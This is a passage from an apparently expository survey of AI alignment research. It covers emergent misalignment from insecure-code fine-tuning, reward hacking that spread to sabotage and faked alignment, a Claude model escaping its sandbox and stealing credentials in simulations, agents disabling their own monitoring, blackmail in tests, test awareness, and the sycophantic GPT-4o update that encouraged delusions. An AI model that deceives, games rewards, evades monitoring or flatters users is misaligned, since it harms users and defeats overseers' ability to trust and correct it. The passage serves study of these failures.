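It is similarly unclear whether a large language model has learned to do what graders reward or what its developers want, because the two usually coincide in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by fine-tuning two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded a certain programming style while OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, and in the other set the preferences were reversed. The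 difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew over the run and also affected honesty. A late version's choice to break or keep a promise when finishing a task depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded finishing or honesty, but this belief made little difference in an early version. A model like the late version could pass an honesty test because it expects the test to reward honesty.

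### Go programs that lost to weak play

An agent with the right goal can also fail. The Go program KataGo plays far better than people, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that beat it without playing strong Go. These opponents had learned in training to steer the game into positions KataGo misjudges. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting these weaknesses.

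KataGo looks ahead using the exact rules of Go, so it always correctly predicts the position a move will produce. Its blind spots were in how it evaluated those positions. A system with an accurate world model is therefore not robustly competent if it misjudges some of the states it correctly predicts.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences for Go programs, one of which replaced the program's network with a different type. The defences could protect a program from the original attackers, but all three defended systems remained vulnerable to the same general kind of attack. Go should be a good place to fix this weakness, since nothing about the game forces a program to play worse against ordinary opponents in order to play better against strange ones.

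### Whether scale closes the gap

Larger models often do better in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, but the gap between the two can still widen in relative terms. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) found that larger or pretrained models often reduced error more in the conditions they had trained on than in changed ones. If a model's error falls from 10 to 4 in familiar conditions and from 20 to 12 in changed ones, the change in conditions now triples its error instead of doubling it. This is still progress for a user who cares about absolute error, but the model's score in familiar conditions has become a less reliable basis for inferring safety.

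The most favourable evidence comes from *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), which studies models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. It proves that, in a simplified type of transformer, the largest task change a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so doubling it takes four times the capacity. Experiments on 21 pretrained language models qualitatively matched this trend, though very deep models gained less.

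What a model has to predict also affects how it performs under changed conditions. An ordinary classifier predicts only the label, so it may learn just one reliable cue. A generative classifier learns what examples of each class look like as a whole and picks the class that makes the new example most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that enlarging generative classifiers improved their performance under changed conditions on two benchmarks, while ordinary classifiers benefited little from extra size. On a third benchmark, with limited training data, a model 5.5 times as large did worse under changed conditions. The first two results give some support to Sutskever's view that predicting everything about the data requires more understanding than predicting one feature of it.

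More data doesn't remove the need to choose well among models. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) found that the data developers used to compare versions and decide when to stop training became more important as the training set grew. When those data resembled the training set, extra training examples improved one common type of model less under changed conditions, or even made it slightly worse.

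These studies mostly concern specialised models much smaller than the leading chatbots. They suggest that scale helps a good deal, but none shows that scale alone closes the gap.

### Broad misbehaviour from insecure code

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for simple code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazis and, when a user complained about her husband, suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected group of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger group, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The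 researchers named this emergent misalignment.

Owain Evans, in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the work he co-authored, described the comparisons that helped to narrow down the cause.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaw undisclosed | Up to 20% |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, with a reason | Almost none |
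| Compliance with harmful requests | Almost none |

Training on similar code was harmless when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, so the code alone did not cause the problem. The fine-tuning had not simply removed the model's safety training either, since the model still refused most harmful requests. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Its broader misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger, so a test without the trigger would have missed it.

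Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result.

Later data sets produced stronger effects. Quanta Magazine reports that models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice gave malicious answers up to 40 per cent of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found rates between 27 and 35 per cent for these three subjects. However, *Position* (2026) found rates of about 5 per cent after fine-tuning on odd but harmless preferences, similar to some results from malicious data. A rate of a few per cent may therefore reflect general disruption from fine-tuning rather than anything the model learned about malice.

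Among OpenAI's models, the more capable ones seemed to become more misaligned. GPT-4o mini showed almost no misalignment unless the researchers asked for code, GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 showed more. The sample is small, and other researchers have since produced strong effects in much smaller models with better-designed data. But it makes sense that a model would need to recognise undisclosed flaws as harmful before it could generalise from them to other harmful behaviour.

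### What the fine-tuning data implied

Evans's explanation starts from the idea that an insecure answer is evidence about the assistant that gave it. Suppose an ordinary assistant would slip an undisclosed flaw into its code 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one 50 per cent of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. Even if those odds started at one in a million, four examples would make malice more likely than not. If the user had asked for the flaw, both assistants would have supplied it, and the odds would not change. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever makes the training answers more probable, though it doesn't calculate these odds.

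An assistant that was malicious only when writing code would fit the data just as well, so the data are underspecified in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. Evans points out that they contained no examples of good behaviour to count against the broader generalisation. Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn the narrow behaviour if training also penalises changes in its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, models tended to become generally misaligned, a solution that achieved lower loss and was more stable. Queloz and Beckmann treat a preference for simple models as a protection against superficial correlations, but here the simpler solution, general misalignment, was more dangerous than the narrow one.

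To find the mechanism behind emergent misalignment, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, strengthened each one to test its effect, and kept the ten with the greatest effect on misalignment.

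Wang and colleagues called the most powerful feature the "toxic persona" feature because it normally responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm and satire. Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the characters likely to give it, along with their other habits.

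If that is right, the problem partly stems from good prediction. A network that has to predict a villain's next line benefits from representing villains, as Sutskever's network benefits from representing the murderer's motives. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

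### How well the explanation predicts

Wang and colleagues chose their ten features because they affected misalignment, so that effect is not an independent test. Their results on other models are more convincing. When 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, although the model scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

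The rise at 5 per cent may have been a warning of what more bad data would do, rather than a sign of hidden misbehaviour. But the feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored zero on the main behavioural test, but other tests showed that it was more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight, so the feature had indicated a real problem that the main test missed.

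On this explanation, fine-tuning strengthens an existing character rather than building a new one, so the change should also be easy to reverse. Training a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues caution that they were looking for a known misbehaviour that an automatic grader could easily recognise, and an unknown one would be harder to find.

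Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the explanation that bad fine-tuning makes a model adopt an evil persona. Using the model's internal activity before any bad fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples. Closer questions later received more malicious answers, and the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When they put the same content into a different format, such as bad medical advice turned into code, misalignment fell by about half on average. A model that had fully adopted an evil persona should have been less sensitive to such details.

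They also disputed Soligo and colleagues' finding that different data sets lead to the same internal representation of misalignment. The representations from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code representation from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

This is good evidence against a single switch for evil. It is weaker evidence against personas in general, since Wang and colleagues had also found that insecure code activated a different mix of features than bad advice did. The correlation of −0.73 is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions about single answers would be less accurate. Distance indicates where misbehaviour will spread but doesn't explain why it is malicious rather than, say, incompetent. The two accounts may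 describe different parts of the same process.

### Changing what cheating implies

In a study published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Such cheating is called reward hacking. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and pretend to be aligned.

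If the broader misbehaviour came from what cheating implied about the assistant, changing that implication should prevent it. The researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour no longer spread. This technique, called inoculation prompting, works on the same principle as having the user ask for insecure code. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that forbidding cheating made the misbehaviour worse. That also fits this explanation, because cheating when it is clearly forbidden implies a worse character.

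In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated both the problem and the remedy with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. With inoculation prompts, models that cheated were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. They also cite another replication that found no measurable benefit from the prompts in the models it tested.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same idea before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as useful because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model then described cheating favourably, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

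The model's stated belief was thus a poor guide to how it would generalise, much as Haiku's description of carrying the one was a poor guide to how it added. The result also shows that the explanation is incomplete. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create new associations but struggle to override existing ones, such as the link between cheating and bad character. When they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views previously unconnected to it, models that learned to cheat adopted those views.

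Reward hacking doesn't always lead to general malice. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It never made such attacks before this training. Yet the trained model seemed aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or sabotage of research. Its behaviour looks like that of the agent in CoinRun, which pursued something that had always coincided with success in training.

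Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that the model was misaligned. In a later assessment of actual security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment this severe.

### How far broader data can go

Developers may not need a theory of these failures, because more capable models and more varied training could remove most of them. There is a good deal of evidence for that. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, concerns tests in which a model can resort to blackmail or other misconduct. In one such test, Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed people in up to 96 per cent of cases, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly. Some of that improvement may come from models recognising the test, as the experiment that suppressed this awareness showed for Sonnet 4.5.

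Training on varied material improved behaviour more than close practice for the tests. When Anthropic trained a model on good behaviour in situations very like the tests, misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding reasoning about values to the same answers reduced it to 3 per cent. Anthropic achieved the same improvement with a much smaller and very different data set, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the model advised them. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

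The most effective data in these experiments included explanations of why some actions were better than others. This supports both the use of broader data and the view that explicit principles help a model generalise, but it doesn't show that the model's own mechanism is explicit. Anthropic also admits that its auditing can't yet rule out catastrophic actions that Claude might take on its own.

Training data also has to vary in ways that separate things that would otherwise occur together. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout, enemies and obstacles, but this did not distinguish the coin from the end of the level, whereas moving the coin in a few levels did. Developers can easily make such a change if they already suspect which two things a model might confuse. Otherwise the data will include it only by chance, and in the case of insecure code, the experts had not anticipated the problem.

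## Comparisons across models and records from deployment

If better prediction brings the abilities that safety depends on, then among the models companies have released over the years, those that predict better should have more of these abilities. Outsiders could hardly check this for the leading chatbots until late 2026, because developers kept their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI published its losses in November, and Anthropic published a loss curve in December.

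### OpenAI's perplexity record

OpenAI's record covers 13 base models (models that have been pretrained but not fine-tuned), from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased internal model. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. It measured log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, equates with the loss calculated using natural logarithms. The results are therefore in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

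GPT-4o's log-perplexity is about 0.90, so it gave the correct next token a probability of about 40.7 per cent on average (the geometric mean, e^−0.90). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of the evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out the internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Starting from GPT-4o's level, a year at the earlier rate would raise this average to 41.6 per cent, and a year at the later rate to 47.5 per cent.

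In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that prediction improved little in the early part of the record. GPT-5.2's base model predicted code only slightly better than GPT-4's did, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, which was just a larger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason in writing.

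SimpleToM tests social understanding with stories about things like mouldy crisps and hidden snakes. GPT-5 scored 64.4 per cent at predicting people's behaviour in these stories, compared with 49.5 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI's base models hardly improved at predicting code over the same period, so better text prediction is unlikely to explain most of the gain. This inference is uncertain, because a model could get better at predicting stories without getting better at predicting code.

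The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the record may not correct for that. Suppose a piece of code used to take 1,000 tokens, with a total surprisal of 900 nats, or 0.90 per token. If the new tokenizer splits it into 950 tokens and the model predicts the code equally well, the total stays at 900 nats but the average rises to 0.947 per token. The model would appear to have lost about two years of progress at the earlier rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

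Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity, along with other measurements, to set common limits that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki raises: losses are hard to compare across companies, they are far removed from evaluations that anyone can act on, they miss advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

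Some of the loss is randomness that no predictor can remove, and the size of this floor is unknown, which matters for any argument from loss to understanding. A fall from 0.90 to 0.75 removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor for this code is 0.6, but less than a fifth if the floor is 0.1. Even someone who knew the floor could not tell from the loss which abilities a model has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's scale. Raschka also stresses that the record measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well the two correlate.

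### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The main limitation of loss is that it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. They combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks into one number.

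| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts best of the four models but ranks third in ability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differ in ability, scoring 130, 133 and 140, despite nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

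These scores measure ability, but the argument should apply at least as strongly to safe behaviour, because developers mostly teach it after pretraining. Two models built from the same base model can differ in whether they flatter, deceive or cheat, even though the base model's loss is the same for both.

Kaplan also objects that a company could make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model never outputs the letter Z. It gives probability zero to every token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the company makes the model give those tokens a millionth of their proper probability. This raises the loss on each of them by 13.8 nats and the average loss by 0.0138, which would hide more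 than seven months of progress at the pre-2026 rate.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The Claude model that attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key had learned in such environments. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

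Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on perplexity. They think auditors could catch the crudest manipulation of the figure, though it may be unclear what counts as manipulation if, for instance, a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once. They also think today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

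### How much improves when prediction does not

The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 rests on a handful of models. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of the effect from 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov measured the base models' log-perplexity on text published after their training data ended, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

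capability score = a − b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the scores. The value of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0, so if two models had equally good base predictors, one released a year later would score about seven points higher. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. The value of c was 52 per cent of that gain, with an interval from 35 to 75.

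On these figures, about half of the recent progress in open models would have happened without any improvement in base prediction. The release date stands in for everything else that changed, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the estimate doesn't show which of these was responsible. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, particularly if a limit on perplexity forced companies to put all their effort into later training.

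The study helps answer one objection to OpenAI's record, that newer models may predict code better merely because companies now train them on more of it. Ivanov used three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous data). A model's perplexity on one correlated strongly with its perplexity on the others, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the result. Correlations were weaker on some individual data sets, and Ivanov did not isolate text whose prediction depends on noticing a manipulator.

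### Which safety scores rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) examined which safety measures improve as models improve in general. They collected many language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounted for the most variation between models. They treated each model's combined score as its general capability. Then they ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

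| Correlation with capability | What the safety benchmarks measured |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Agreement with ordinary moral judgements; avoiding popular misconceptions; answers that raters prefer |
| Weak | Social bias; resistance to jailbreaks; calibration error |
| Strongly negative | Absence of knowledge useful for making weapons |

Ren and colleagues worried that companies could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They recommended that safety research focus on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

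Whether a property appears to improve with capability depends heavily on how the benchmark defines it. Calibration error and the Brier score are both meant to show whether a model's confidence is justified, but only the Brier score reliably improved with capability. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the model's stated confidence in its answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is always 90 per cent confident and is right 90 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. The first model scores better because it is right more often, although its confidence is no better justified than the second's.

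The pattern in the table fits the distinction between having a competence and using it. Better models know more about the world, including what people consider wrong and which popular beliefs are false. They also know more about weapons, which is why that correlation runs in the opposite direction. Resisting a jailbreak depends more on what a model does with its knowledge while someone is searching for a weakness. However, these are correlations among models from 2024, and the companies with the most capable models may also have spent the most on safety training, so the correlations can't show that better prediction caused any of the improvements.

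### Admitting ignorance

A model with more knowledge will be wrong less often, but it may be no more likely to say that it doesn't know when it can't answer a question. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests knowledge and this tendency separately. To calculate its "hallucination rate", the firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and finds the share where the model guessed instead of saying that it didn't know.

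In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported guessing rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, it reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The titles refer to the firm's index of general ability. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra were both near the top of that index, but their guessing rates differed by a factor of about five.

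The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, so it has to be read together with accuracy. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest, it makes about 12 false statements. A second model that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 11 per cent of the rest makes about 7. A user who can't check the answers might reasonably prefer the second model for some purposes, even though it answers half as many questions correctly.

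One likely reason for such differences is what developers reward. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 per cent sure. A model with a perfectly accurate estimate of its own uncertainty would therefore behave differently under the two rules. The published rates don't show whether Astra failed to detect when it was likely to be wrong, or detected this and guessed anyway. The models also ran at different effort settings, and no common measure of prediction loss exists for Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so these figures can't show how guessing changes with predictive accuracy.

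At least one property useful for safety seems to get worse as prediction improves. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower base-model perplexity, which means better prediction, is associated with better reasoning that the model does not write down and that a monitor therefore cannot read.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Deployment exposes AI systems to situations that researchers didn't anticipate when they built benchmarks. OpenAI described in unusual detail how benchmark results differed from behavior in deployment for a failed update in April 2025.

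OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April. Users found that it praised almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

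OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release. Its automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. Its safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the checks that could hold up a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Only the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model, had reservations. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned with tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

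The trial with users could not have been an independent check, because it relied on what users liked, and the update had introduced a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people enjoy flattery, training on their ratings produces a more flattering model, which then also does better in the trial. Williams and colleagues' model learned to encourage harmful behaviour from much the same signal, though the users were simulated.

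In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including the ratings, better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A made-up example shows how this can happen. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Developers then add up to three more signals, each with a fifth of the main signal's weight. Each added signal gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The table shows the weighted averages.

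| Signals added | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| One | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Two | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Three | 0.69 | 0.71 |

If a team tested each signal separately, honesty would score higher than flattery every time. Flattery scores higher only when the signals are combined, and reinforcement learning will then find it, because a reward that is right on average guarantees little once a system searches for whatever scores highest. Checking every combination quickly becomes a lot of work, since three changes allow 8 versions and ten allow 1,024.

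This could have happened without the model becoming worse at predicting text or at understanding people. OpenAI describes each such update as new training applied to a pretrained model. If the two versions of GPT-4o shared a base model, they would have the same number in the perplexity record.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or flaws in personality, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish the known limitations of each update. It acknowledged that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real use would keep revealing subtler problems.

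### Chatbots and delusions

Flattery is most dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares collect such cases in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book about the risk of human extinction from AI. In one, a moderator of an online forum about AI sentience pleaded for help because so many people there were caught up in delusions. In another, ChatGPT and Grok reinforced the beliefs of a group interested in UFOs.

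The most serious case involved a chat group built around a bot running Llama 3.1 405B. By one participant's account, members came to believe they were cosmic deities, and the bot responded as if this were true. One woman, who said she had no history of mental illness, entered a psychiatric ward within a week of first using a language model. The bot continued while she was away, used persuasive language to keep people from leaving, and encouraged another member's talk of suicide.

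Yudkowsky and Soares argue that ignorance can't explain such behaviour, because a language model asked in the abstract whether it should encourage a psychotic person's delusions will say that this is harmful and unethical. They take the cases as early evidence that an AI which knows what friendly behaviour is won't necessarily behave that way. They think training has given these systems a mixture of strange drives, perhaps towards a particular kind of user satisfaction or an upbeat rhythm in their replies. These drives produce helpful behaviour in ordinary conversations but not in extreme ones, just as running to the right in CoinRun reliably led to the coin only until the coin was moved.

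They also mention a rival explanation, that the model has the knowledge when someone asks a direct question but has trouble accessing it six hours into a conversation with a distressed person. The SimpleToM results make this quite plausible, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet often failed to apply what it knew about Mary until the researchers reminded it, and a drive to misjudge shoppers is an implausible cause of that lapse. However, the research on jailbreaks found models that complied with requests they still classified as harmful, so a model can have the relevant knowledge available when it acts and still not act on it.

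News reports, posts and screenshots aren't enough to show which explanation is right, but the two make different predictions. If the model has lost access to what it knows, a reminder in the middle of the conversation should help a great deal, and researchers who examine its internal activity should find little sign that it represents the user as ill or the reply as harmful. If the model is pursuing something else, researchers should find those representations, and the reminder should help less.

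The bot in the chat group is harder to interpret because its developers had instructed it to blur the line between reality and fiction. After a hundred pages of mystical dialogue, more mystical dialogue is an accurate prediction, and the instruction makes it even more likely. The bot's behavior may therefore be better evidence of the instruction's effect than of any drive the model had.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their theory predicts a long list of such cases. The cases do fit the theory, but Yudkowsky and Soares chose the list, and a theory that AI systems behave strangely in unusual situations would fit almost any list of strange behaviour. Their narrower point is stronger, because whichever explanation is right, a model that can say an action is harmful can still do it.

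### Harm that the records miss

Companies with full access to their systems also struggle to find out why those systems act as they do. OpenAI admitted in October that it had no satisfying explanation for two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

It is even harder to tell from reported cases how common a harm is. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and one in 5,000 would develop psychosis in a given year whether or not they used it. Then 100,000 users will develop psychosis that year even if the chatbot causes none of the cases. Many of them will have talked to it about their delusions, and some of the transcripts will look alarming. To find out whether the chatbot raises the rate, researchers would have to compare similar people who used it differently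 or, better, users whom the company had randomly assigned to different versions.

Small trials can't rule out rare but serious harm. If 10,000 people try a new version and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as three in 10,000, since a rate that high would produce no cases about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, 150,000 of 500 million users would be seriously harmed.

People are also more likely to report harm that they can recognise. Suppose one version of a chatbot harms 1,000 users in obvious ways and 10% of them complain, while the next version harms 4,000 users more subtly and only 1% complain. Complaints fall from 100 to 40, and the company may believe that it has fixed the problem. The flattering version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days partly because its flattery was so obvious. An update that flattered people a little less, or flattered only those who wouldn't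 mind, might have stayed in use.

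## Whether the people responsible must understand the system

### What testing alone can establish

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests of an AI system and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance drops to 5 per cent when np is about 3. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

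p < 3/n

With 10,000 tests and no failures, the limit is three failures in 10,000 uses. If people use the system a million times a day, that limit allows up to 300 failures a day. To rule out more than one a day, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

Some industries need far lower failure rates. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites commercial aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Demonstrating this through flying alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 300 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

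Knowing how a system is built can greatly reduce the testing needed to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. If a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail together, and each fails independently once in 1,000 times, all three will fail together once in a billion. About 3,000 tests of each safeguard without a failure would support the one-in-1,000 figure, but they don't show that the safeguards fail independently. Engineers find shared points of failure by studying the design. If all three safeguards rely on one sensor that fails once in 10,000 times, they will fail together at least 100,000 times as often as claimed.

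The limit of 3/n also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1 per cent of a chatbot's conversations last for hours and it fails in a tenth of those, but the developer tests only short ones. Every test may pass, yet the chatbot will fail in 1,000 of every million conversations. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system, because there is practically no limit to what people can ask it to do.

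The system must also behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not resort to blackmail in any of 180 runs, which by the formula puts its blackmail rate below 1.7 per cent. The rate rose to 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of the test. More runs of the original test would have lowered the calculated limit without revealing this increase.

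Navaie therefore wants researchers to treat a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, meaning tests the claim would probably fail if it were false. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and safe models always pass. If unsafe models pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe only from 50 to 53 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if unsafe models pass 5 per cent of the time. Repeating the weaker test helps little if an unsafe model can recognise it, since that model will pass every time.

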